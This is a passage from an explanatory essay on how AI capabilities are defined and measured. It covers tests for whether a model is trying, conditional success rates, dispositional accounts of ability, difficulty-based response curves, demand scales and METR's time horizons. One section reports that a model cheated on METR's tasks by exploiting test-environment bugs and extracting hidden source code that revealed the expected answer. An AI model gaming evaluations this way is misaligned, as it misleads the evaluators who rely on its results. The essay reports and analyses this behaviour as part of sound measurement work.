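But the test is looser than the definition behind it, because a model that multiplies instead of adding also passes. It answers 782 to 23 + 34, gives a different number when 23 becomes 24, and gives 782 again when only the wording changes. To tell adding from multiplying, the tester needs a change that affects the sum and the product differently. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33, for example, leaves the sum at 57 but raises the product from 782 to 792. Since changing the numbers doesn't always change the correct answer, it is better to check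 whether the model's answers change as the task requires than whether they change at all. Harding and Sharadin tell testers to look for inputs on which the rival explanations give different results, but they don't include this in the test itself.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that analyse scientific data. It notes that no single run can establish whether an answer came from the data, because that depends on what the system would have answered if the data had been different. For example, a system asked which type of cell expresses a certain gene most strongly may give the textbook answer without using the measurements. The proposed method pairs each item with altered versions of its data and checks whether the answer follows the data. The researchers have verified the correct response for each version, so a change in the wrong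 direction doesn't count as a pass.

### From 57% to 95%

In the full protocol, the tester puts many questions to the model under each of several sets of background conditions. The tester then applies a test for trying, chosen and registered in advance, to each output and discards those that fail. The model is able to do the task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions.

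Suppose a tester gives a model 100 addition problems with one prompt. Sixty of the answers pass the test for trying. The other 40 are refusals and stock phrases, which a benchmark would mark wrong. Of the 60 that pass, 57 are right. The raw success rate is therefore 57%, while the conditional success rate is 57 out of 60, or 95%.

If the discarded answers are all wrong, the two rates are related by

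P(success) = P(tries) × P(success | tries),

which here is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. A raw score combines how often a model tries with how well it does when it tries. Harding and Sharadin use this to explain why different techniques for improving scores work. Worked examples in the prompt help to show the model which task to do, so they mostly raise the first factor. If they raised it from 0.60 to 0.90, the raw score would go up to 85.5% with no change in how well the model adds. Asking a model to write out its steps raises the second factor. Training on people's preferences between outputs lowers the first factor for harmful requests and, Harding and Sharadin argue, usually leaves the second alone. They therefore recommend reporting how often a model tries as a separate result.

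The raw score can also be too high. If ten of the 40 discarded answers had been right by coincidence, the raw score would be 67%, while the conditional rate would still be 95%.

A high conditional rate is less precise when the tester has discarded most of the answers. If the tester keeps 60 of 100 answers and 57 of those are right, the rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 98%. If the tester keeps only 20 and 19 are right, the rate is still 95%, but the interval widens to about 76% to 99%.

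The discarded questions may also differ from the retained ones. For example, the model may have tried only the sums that involve no carrying. If it had tried all 100 problems and the 60 retained outcomes had stayed the same, it could have got anywhere from 57 to 97 right, depending on the other 40. With 20 retained, the range is 19 to 99. Testing more problems of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but not this range. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming a capability when a model tries only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that testers then look for evidence inside the model.

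### What the behavioural test cannot settle

For some tasks, every change to the input matters. Rewording a sentence that a model has to translate, for example, calls for a different translation, so there may be nothing to vary for the second part of the test. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and also that it's often unclear how much rewording is needed to rule out memorization. For example, a model that has memorized an exam question may still recognize it after someone changes the names.

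A more general difficulty is that any set of outputs fits more than one explanation. A model that has learned a rule for adding two-digit numbers and a model that has stored all 8,100 sums give the same answers to two-digit problems. If the capability is just to give the right sum, both models have it. The difference matters for capabilities that we define partly by how the model does the task, such as understanding a sentence as opposed to tracking which words tend to occur together. No behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin say that testers may then have to examine and intervene on the model's internal states. Their definition allows for this, even if a critic could object that it then depends on an unfinished science, because it refers to the best explanation of the output, and behaviour was only ever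 one source of evidence for that explanation.

### Which prompts are allowed

The definition requires only *some* set of background conditions, which may be too generous. In the framework, a prompting strategy can be any function from questions to inputs. A script could add the two numbers and send the model the prompt "Repeat: 57". The model would then give the right sum every time.

Harding and Sharadin say that the requirement of trying excludes prompts like this one, because the model is repeating and not adding, though they concede that ruling out such conditions takes some work. The definition does exclude these prompts, but a careless version of the behavioural test would not detect the repetition. If the tester changes 23 to 24 and runs the script again, the prompt becomes "Repeat: 58" and the answer changes just as an adder's would. The tester has to change the question while leaving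 any hints in the prompt unchanged.

A harder case is a model that can add long numbers only when the prompt contains complete instructions for column addition. Its answers are correct, and they change with the numbers but not with the wording, so by this definition it can add. But by the same definition, a model that follows instructions well can do nearly anything for which someone can write instructions. Similarly, if a cook can make a soufflé only with the recipe open, most people would mention the recipe when describing what the cook can do.

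Harding and Sharadin offer a narrower notion, deployment-specific ability. The tester fixes whatever the user of a product cannot change and varies the rest. In a chat application, usually only the prompt varies. The test questions should also be ones that would come up in use. In this sense, the Kevin who relies on memory can detect forgeries at an auction house that sells only vases he has seen before. The narrower notion makes a claim about ability more precise, but it doesn't exclude the instructions for column addition, because a user can type them in.

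The word "some" also makes it much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. One successful set of conditions confirms the capability, but no finite number of failed prompts proves that no other prompt would work. The same asymmetry affects comparisons between models. Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison should use the best conditions for each model, as one would let Kevin and a rival expert each work in their preferred light. They criticize HELM, a large benchmark project, for giving all models the same prompts. But if a developer tries 500 prompts on its own model and five on a competitor's, the comparison will favour its own model even if the two are equally capable.

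*Learned but Not Expressed* (March 2026) gives a small example of the easier direction, showing that a model can do something. It concerns solutions that don't work by ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural ones. To check that three models could produce such solutions, the researchers explicitly asked each model for them 30 times, and each complied in 80 to 87% of the trials. That is good evidence that the models can do it, since an explicit request gives them little help in producing the content. But the researchers added these trials after the main study, without registering a procedure in advance, and they don't regard the percentages as a general measure of capability.

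### A model that succeeds with one prompt

Other definitions of having a capability differ from this one, and the differences are clearest for a model that succeeds only in unusual conditions. Suppose there are 20 ways to word an addition problem. With 19 of them, a model never gives the right answer. With the twentieth, which asks for the total line of a shop receipt, it's right 95% of the time. (This example is also invented.)

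Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability by an average. A model has it if its expected score, over a range of questions and a range of prompts, stays significantly above some baseline and survives small changes in the wording of both. In symbols, the first part is

E[m(q, p)] ≥ τ,

where m(q, p) is the score on question q with prompt p, and τ is the baseline. If the 20 wordings count equally, the receipt model's average is 95% ÷ 20, or 4.75%. This may be detectably above a baseline of zero, but the model fails the requirement about small changes if, for example, it stops working when "receipt" becomes "bill". They would still not describe the capability as absent, because they call a capability *latent* if prompting or a change to the model's internal activations can bring it out, and *absent* only if the model would need training to acquire it.

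The average depends on how much each prompt counts, as with the weighted cases of breaking glass. If 80% of users worked in shops and used the receipt wording, the average would be 76%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, judge whether a model can solve a problem by the probability that it does so when it generates many answers. They count the model as incapable if this probability is below about 0.023 and capable if it is at least 0.125. In between, the problem is in a transitional state.

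The lower threshold comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If an event doesn't occur in n trials, then with 95% confidence its probability is at most about 3/n. Wang and colleagues use 128 trials, which gives a threshold of 3/128, or about 0.023. The upper threshold comes from a budget of eight attempts. With a probability of 1/8 on each, the expected number of correct answers is one.

Even when the expected number of successes is one, the chance that all eight attempts fail is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. The threshold also works only if lucky guesses are rare. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guesser succeeds with probability 0.25 and so would count as capable.

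The definition doesn't treat the prompt as a separate variable, so the result for the receipt model depends on which prompt the tester uses. The probability is 0.95 with the receipt wording, which makes the model capable, and zero with any other wording, which makes it incapable. If the tester draws a wording at random for each attempt, the probability is 0.0475, which puts the problem in the transitional range.

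*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two further options. One is to say that a model has a capability *over a domain* if its outputs approximately match a certain function for a stated set of inputs. The other is to look for a circuit, a group of connected parts inside the model that carries out the computation. On that view, a model that contains a circuit for addition has the capability even if the circuit is never active.

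| Definition | Can the receipt model add? |
|---|---|
| Orthodox: succeeds in some conditions | Yes |
| Harding and Sharadin | Yes, if the receipt answers pass the test for trying |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Not reliably present, but latent |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, no or transitional, depending on the prompt |
| Matching a function over a domain | Yes for receipt prompts, no for the others |
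| Containing a circuit | Yes, if there is a circuit that adds |

Asking for a receipt gives the model no information about the sum, so the model itself must be doing the addition. This is a good reason to say that it has a capability that the other prompts fail to elicit. But "this model can add" would mislead a customer who plans to use ordinary prompts. The domain definition avoids this because it requires the speaker to name the inputs, although someone who knows only that the receipt prompt works may not know which other inputs the domain includes.

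The choice of definition also affects a dispute about what training does. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured how a model's internal activations differed between when it reasoned step by step and when it didn't. They adapted this difference to a smaller model and added it to that model's activations as it ran. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training. They conclude that the method amplified a latent capability by making successful lines of reasoning more likely.

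Wang and colleagues also think that training makes existing skills more reliable, but they describe the result as a new capability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, so it is capable of each step but incapable of the whole problem. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, which is above the upper threshold. Whether this is a new capability or a latent one that became easier to bring out depends at least partly on how "capability" is defined. Using one definition before training and the other after it would give a spurious answer.

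A final alternative is to treat a capability as a hidden quantity that explains a system's successes across many tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) takes this approach and extends it to propensities.

### Are abilities dispositions at all?

The dispositional account of AI requires abilities to be dispositions, but Harding and Sharadin's definition doesn't, since it only uses the form of a conditional. Some philosophers have argued that human abilities are not dispositions. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* (2019) examines two proposals. One is that an ability is a disposition to do something when you try to. The other, which goes back to Ryle, is that an ability is a disposition to do something successfully when you do it at all.

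Both proposals explain how interference can block an ability without removing it. Someone who can do a handstand still has that ability on a shaky boat, just as a fragile glass is still fragile when packed in padding. This was the main attraction of replacing Moore's simple conditional with a disposition.

Some abilities can't be exercised by trying, which is a problem for defining ability in terms of trying. A brilliant poet may sit at her desk for days and produce nothing, then think of the poem while washing the dishes. Vetter adds the ability to play absent-mindedly with one's jewellery. Michael Fara, who defends the proposal, replies that one can try indirectly, as people try to fall asleep by doing long division in their heads. The poet could try to write a poem by going for a walk. Vetter thinks this counts too much as trying. A person who can't swim can take lessons, which would lead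 to swimming, but this doesn't mean that they can swim now.

The second proposal handles the poet correctly, but it becomes trivial for simple actions. Raising your arm at all means raising it successfully, so "if they raised their arm, it would be up" is true of everyone with an arm, including someone who is paralysed.

Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, raise two problems that they think go deeper. The first is that a disposition has to show itself fairly reliably in the right conditions, but some abilities don't. Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he nearly always fails when he tries. The second problem involves Betty, a patient whose coma prevents her from having any thoughts but leaves intact every mechanism that would take her from one thought to the next. She has all the relevant dispositions and would succeed if she tried to add 279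 and 315 in her head, but in one important sense she can't add them, because she can't begin. Vetter and Jaster conclude that abilities and dispositions seem to have slightly different structures, though they don't consider the question settled.

Some of these objections have little force for language models. The poet at the sink is trying in Harding and Sharadin's thin sense, because the best explanation of her words is that they are directed at producing a poem. The arm-raising case has no close parallel in language models, because someone outside the model sets the task and marks the answer, which makes attempting the task separate from succeeding at it.

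Bolt's case carries over to models. A model that proves a hard theorem once in 500 attempts is below Wang and colleagues' lower threshold, but many mathematicians would say that it can prove the theorem. A single success seems to count for more when the failures are near misses. Bolt's slower races are still very fast, while UNIFORM's other outputs are gibberish. None of the definitions in the table depends on how close the failures are.

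In a case like Betty's, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that developers have trained so thoroughly that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. They would like to say that the model has lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest requiring that the model have a practically available action that would typically result in hate speech if the model tried it. They measure an action's availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as doing it, so availability is a matter of degree. A standard language model gives every token some probability, however small, so someone has to decide how improbable an action must be to count as unavailable.

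They regard a retrained model as a different model, but also hold that if a very small amount of training brings out a behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the original model was already capable of it. If the carefully trained model produced hate speech after a few minutes of retraining, that would be evidence that it had the ability all along, even though it lacked the ability according to the repair.

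Vetter allows that "ability" may have several overlapping meanings, with a different account for each. In that case, an account that works for playing the piano doesn't automatically apply to language models, and anyone who extends it to them has to argue for doing so. In *Adaptive abilities*, Mayr and Vetter propose that adaptivity, a feature of how an agent exercises abilities, distinguishes them from mere dispositions. This suggests looking at how a model adjusts during a task as well as how often it succeeds.

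Voudouris and colleagues define the stimulus condition of a capability as a task of a certain difficulty. Their definition doesn't require the model to try, so they don't need to say what trying is. But a refusal then counts as a failure, as in the explosives example, so they need another way to tell refusal from inability. Their definition suits Bolt better than a simple threshold does, because it accounts for how his chance of success changes as the target time gets shorter.

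## Capability as a curve of success against difficulty

If we plot Usain Bolt's chance of running 100 metres within a target time against that time, the curve describes his ability more fully than any single race does. Voudouris and colleagues propose describing the capabilities of AI systems in the same way. They replace the target time with one or more *task demands*, which are features of a task that make success harder and that testers can measure without looking at who succeeds. A *response curve* gives the probability that one fixed system will show a behaviour at each value of such features.

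### The formula and its commitments

They write the curve as

p(v | π, θ).

Here v is a behaviour, such as giving the correct answer, π stands for the features of the context that affect the behaviour, and θ stands for the properties of the system that interact with those features. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that a system with properties θ does v in context π. A tester keeps the system the same, changes π and records how often v occurs. Nobody observes θ directly, so testers have to infer what they can about it from the results.

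For Vetter's vase Ming, v is breaking, π is the force of the blow, and the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 5 newtons. A language model's curve usually slopes more gently, because the same model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, and because problems that are alike in one demand differ in others.

Voudouris and colleagues say that any serious account of dispositions has three commitments. One is that a disposition has a *causal basis* in the system, which sets them apart from Ryle. For mathematical capability, they name the model's parameters and architecture, which combine with the problem to produce a right or wrong answer. This rules out features that merely correlate with failure. Suppose a benchmark lists its easy problems first. A problem's position would then predict whether a model solves it, but shuffling the list would not change any of the model's answers,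 so position does not belong in π.

The other commitments are that dispositions come in degrees and that we can compare systems' dispositions even if nobody has tested the systems in identical contexts. A response curve represents degrees easily, and one of Manley and Wasserman's complaints about conditionals was that they do not. Comparing systems is harder because their curves can cross.

### Measuring the demands before the test

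To measure a capability, a tester first chooses one system to test, because a curve that mixes results from several systems doesn't accurately describe any of them. The tester then proposes which features of the task affect success and measures those features before running the system on tasks that vary in them.

Testers need to rate a problem's difficulty before they see whether the model solves it. If they call a problem hard because the model failed it, "the model fails hard problems" is true however the model performs. Counting the steps in a problem avoids this circularity, because the count doesn't depend on whether anyone solves it.

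Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the procedure with arithmetic but report no measurements. They suggest that success depends on how many steps a problem has, how many digits its numbers have and how much carrying it requires. A tester might write 50 problems for every combination of three step counts, three number lengths and two levels of carrying, 900 in all.

The combinations separate causes that usually occur together. Longer numbers tend to need more carrying, so a tester using an ordinary set of problems could not tell whether length or carrying causes a model's errors. But 1234 + 4321 needs no carrying, while 6789 + 5678 needs it in every column, and both sums add four-digit numbers. If a model gets such sums right without carrying and wrong with it, digit length cannot explain the difference.

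Plotting success against several demands gives a surface instead of a curve. Success may drop sharply at some points on the surface, and two demands together may reduce it more than either does alone. A tester who needs one number can read it off the surface, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still succeeds most of the time.

The framework leaves testers to find out what belongs in π. Voudouris and colleagues concede that AI lacks mature theories of what makes tasks difficult for language models, and they call this the central scientific challenge. They compare it to the early history of thermometers, whose makers relied on mistaken theories of heat but made progress because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. Testers still have to say which circumstances count, which is the problem that defeated "standard conditions", but a test can now show that a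 proposed demand is wrong. If a tester varies the number of digits, holds everything else constant and success does not change, digit length was the wrong hypothesis.

### Two systems that both score 50%

Suppose the only demand is the number of steps, d, and that two systems follow the curve

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(6 − d))).

This is a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near 1 to near 0. Both systems succeed half the time at six steps. The number *a* sets how steeply success falls around that point. It is 2 for system A and 0.5 for system B.

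| Problems | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| 6 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 9 steps | 0.2% | 18.2% |
| Average, equal numbers of each | 50% | 50% |
| Average, three 3-step problems for every 6-step problem | 87% | 74% |
| Average, three 9-step problems for every 6-step problem | 13% | 26% |

On a test with equal numbers of each kind of problem, the two systems' average scores are indistinguishable. On the easier test A leads by 13 points, and on the harder test B leads by about as much. The systems do not change between tests, but their averages do, because an average also depends on which problems the tester chose. A system's curve of success against difficulty does not depend on that choice.

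A is the better choice for three-step problems, but only B has a realistic chance of solving nine-step problems. A can solve problems of up to five steps with at least 80% reliability, while B can do so only up to three steps, although both have a 50% success rate at the same number of steps.

Neither system is more capable at every difficulty, because their curves cross at six steps. As with the thin-rimmed and thin-stemmed glasses, ranking them overall requires deciding how much each kind of case counts, and a response curve lets readers apply their own weights.

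The logistic shape is itself a hypothesis. Suppose system C has about an 11% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, independently of the other steps. It also solves half of the six-step problems, and it solves 71% of the three-step problems and 35% of the nine-step ones. No logistic curve of the kind above passes through all three points. A tester who fitted one anyway would get the midpoint roughly right but misjudge the success rates further from it.

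### Two capabilities from 69 tasks

Real tasks usually make several demands at once, so a failure has several possible explanations. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to separate them. It analyses the results of 68 contestants on 69 simple tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents move around a simulated arena looking for a reward.

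The model describes each task by the reward's size, distance and position relative to the agent. In the model, success requires two capabilities, navigation and vision, and can also depend on a preference for turning left or right and on unexplained noise. For each capability, the model subtracts the task's demand from the agent's capability and puts the difference through a logistic function, which gives a number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the two numbers, because being able to reach the reward doesn't help an agent that cannot see it. An agent with 0.9 for navigation and 0.5 for vision would succeed 45% of the time, leaving noise aside.

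Bayesian inference uses this model to estimate an agent's capabilities from its successes and failures. It starts with vague assumptions about those capabilities and finds the values that make the results most plausible. Suppose an agent fails to reach a small, distant reward. If it reliably reaches large rewards at the same distance but misses small ones nearby, poor vision probably explains the failure. The estimate includes a margin of uncertainty and uses no other agent's results.

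Burden and colleagues found noticeable differences between the navigation and vision capabilities of mid-ranked agents. A single score would have hidden these differences. The method was less informative about the best agents. One succeeded on 99% of the tasks and received the highest possible value for both capabilities because the test contained no rewards that were farther away or smaller. The division into navigation and vision was also the researchers' hypothesis. If success had depended on something they left out, such as memory, the method would have attributed its effects to noise or to one of the capabilities they included.

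### Eighteen scales for language models

Distance is easy to measure in a simulated arena, but there is no standard way to measure how much logical reasoning a law-school question requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to create one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales of demand, each running from 0 to 5 and above, with a description and three sample questions for every level. Eleven scales cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover "extraneous" sources of difficulty, which are how unusual a question is and how long it takes to complete.

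They applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. The language model GPT-4o rated the questions, because rating them by hand on every scale would have been very expensive. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings correlated with the people's agreed ratings, with coefficients from 0.75 to 0.94 depending on the scale. They then ran 15 language models on the questions and drew a response curve for each model on each scale.

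Few questions involve only one demand, so Zhou and colleagues had to prevent other demands from dominating the curve. At level 3 of natural science knowledge, for example, they kept only questions rated 3 or lower on every other demand. For the model Llama-3.1-405B, this left about 3,800 questions. The fitted curve crossed 50% success at level 4.3, which they take as the model's ability. The model would succeed on about half of such questions at that level, and could still fail some below it.

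The model's average on those questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. This illustrates the difference between performance and capability, but copying questions guarantees the result. *New* level-5 questions might be harder or easier for the model than the old ones, which would move the curve. Ability is independent of the choice of questions only to the extent that the scales capture what makes questions difficult.

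The prediction experiments test this more directly. For each language model, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate whether the model would answer a question correctly, given the question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They scored the predictor by the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would giving every question the model's average success rate.

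The predictor scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks held out of training, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks held out of training. Its probabilities stayed fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. It took 300 hours to train for each model tested, while the first predictor took four seconds.

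So the ratings carried over to new material better than the alternatives. The drop to 0.75 came mainly from models that reason at length before answering, which were also the strongest. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that their benchmarks cover. That is plausible, but a demand missing from their list that matters mostly for such models would produce the same pattern.

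GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models. Its successes were the easiest to predict, at 0.88, but Llama-3.1-405B's were close at 0.87, so there is little sign that using GPT-4o as the rater made its own successes easier to predict.

Prediction is still weaker than what Voudouris and colleagues ask for. Zhou and colleagues call their explanations causal, but they used existing questions and did not raise one demand while holding the others fixed. Several of their scales are correlated, with two correlations above 0.8. When fitting the curves, they also added an artificial point at which every model fails at level 20, and gave it half of the total weight. For models that still succeed fairly often at level 5, the estimated ability depends partly on this assumption.

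A later paper, *Scales++* (2025), uses 16 of the demand scales to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for a large benchmark and require less computing. José Hernández-Orallo is an author of the Animal-AI paper, the demand scales and the dispositional account, so the three do not provide independent support for one another.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known response curve for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) plots a model's success rate against a single demand, the time a task takes a human expert. A model's *50% time horizon* is the human working time at which its success rate falls to 50%. The paper put the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

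The hours in a two-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. As METR (2026) explains in a March analysis of its own modelling choices, the curve has the form

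p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the model's results most probable, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β plays the part of a in the example of systems A and B. The two curves have the same shape, except that METR's uses the logarithm of time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

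The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 6 hours with β = 2, 3 hours with β = 1, and 45 minutes with β = 0.5. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, and the slopes for real models are shallow.

Very easy tasks are part of the reason. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the formula gives a model a 0.14% chance of failing a one-minute task. Real models fail more often than that. Fitting a 2% failure rate on one-minute tasks requires lowering β to about 0.6, which reduces the 80% horizon from three hours to about 70 minutes.

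METR measured how much the choice of curve matters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. An analyst changed the data so that the model succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper, so it crossed 80% at a longer task length than before and 50% at a shorter one. Other reasonable curves moved the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two.

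The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. In a list of the measure's limitations published by METR (2026), one of its main authors notes that because the curve has only two parameters, doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The model's results on tasks of about that length are a better guide to which tasks it completes four times in five.

METR compared the curves by how well they predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. Curves with the same slope never cross, so if this holds, the ambiguity in comparing A with B does not arise on these tasks, and one number per model is enough to rank them. But the shared slope may have done best only because there are too few tasks to estimate each model's slope well.

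### One model, three horizons

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

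In the notation of the dispositional account, these estimates are for different behaviours v. Cheating counts as success if v is getting a pass from the scoring program and as failure if v is solving the task within the rules, though a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts resembles Harding and Sharadin's proposal to count only the answers in which the model tries to do the task. It also has the problem they warned about, which is that the model may have tried on too narrow a range of tasks. Discarding attempts left METR with no data for several of its long tasks.

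With a more careful definition of v, a tester would know which number to look for but would still lack the data to calculate it. METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced a different spread.

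### Where the tasks run out

A factor of 24 between the lowest and highest estimates is less surprising at the end of the scale, where a few tasks determine the result, than it would be in the middle. To find where a curve crosses 50%, testers need tasks that the model mostly passes and tasks that it mostly fails. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and according to METR's March analysis, none takes more than 30 hours. METR therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. For a model beyond that point, the curve's position depends largely on its slope, which in turn depends largely on short tasks.

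Estimates become unreliable even before then. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. When METR removed the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the suite, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model had done especially well.

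The human times are also uncertain. METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Its later analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks with the longest ones are likely to include many overestimates, which pushes up the horizons of the best models. One correction would lower these horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

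METR has since extended its scale to longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents its tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review, says the new suite contains tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and best treated as rough. A 40-hour week would be longer than any task in the January suite.

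The horizon also depends on the conditions a model works under. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the same model without letting it write out its reasoning and estimated a horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour. The tasks differed from METR's, so the gap does not measure the value of written reasoning alone, but it would be odd to quote either figure as *the* time horizon of GPT-6 Astra.

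### Does human time make a task difficult?

The time a task takes people meets one requirement of the dispositional account, because METR can establish it without looking at how any AI model performs. But it may not belong in π, because π is supposed to contain causes.

The time a task takes humans cannot literally cause a model to fail. If METR hired faster programmers, the recorded times would fall and the models' answers would stay the same. METR says in its published limitations that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be quicker than the people it hired. Human time is like a problem's position on the sorted list. It predicts failure because the things that slow people down, such as the number of decisions or the amount of code to understand, often make models fail too.

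The time a task takes people only partly captures how difficult it is for a model. If it captured difficulty fully, all two-hour tasks would be about equally hard for the model. METR reports otherwise for GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The smooth curve passing through 50% is therefore largely an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. Some property other than human time separates these tasks, and a fuller account of the capability would have to include it.

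The same problem arises when the tasks change. With the larger suite in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to random noise and to the new tasks, which it thinks likely differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The confidence intervals overlap, so noise may account for a good part of the changes.

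Time horizons differ far more across kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A person can click the right button in a second, so the time a person needs barely reflects how hard the task is for the model. In the November tests, according to Newsroom America, models also had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Length does not explain this failure unless designing an evaluation takes a person much longer than the coding tasks that models now complete.

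Zhou and colleagues go further and count the time a task takes people as an extraneous source of difficulty. Their example is an exercise of ten simple additions, with credit only for getting all ten right. It takes longer than one addition and more people will fail it, but it doesn't require more ability with numbers. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass the exercise only about 60% of the time.

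METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could do them in parallel. The parts of each task are supposed to depend on one another, as in debugging a system where every repair exposes a new fault. That rule is reasonable, but it introduces a second idea of difficulty. On this view, difficulty depends on how many steps rely on earlier ones, and time is a convenient way of counting them.

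Human time is a good enough stand-in for difficulty for some purposes. METR's tasks range from about a second to more than twenty hours of human work, and an error of a factor of two in the human times hardly affects a trend across that range. An early thermometer could likewise show that a room was getting warmer before anyone knew what heat was. According to METR's list of limitations, the rate of growth is the important result, and any one model's horizon should be interpreted with caution. Using human time to make a prediction about a particular new task is much riskier, because the prediction fails wherever human time doesn't match the real causes of difficulty.

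A tester could look for those causes by changing the same task in different ways that each make it take people longer. One version could add steps that each depend on the previous result, and another could add an hour of waiting for a program to finish. If models do worse only when there are more dependent steps, then the number of such steps belongs in π, and human time was a rough measure of that number.

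## What benchmark averages and latent-ability models measure

Most published results for language models are percentages of correct answers, with no measure of how hard the tasks were. Voudouris and colleagues argue that such a percentage does not measure a capability. They object similarly to latent-ability models, a more elaborate method from psychology that infers a hidden ability from patterns of right and wrong answers. Both methods still measure something that testers need for some purposes.

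### What an average estimates

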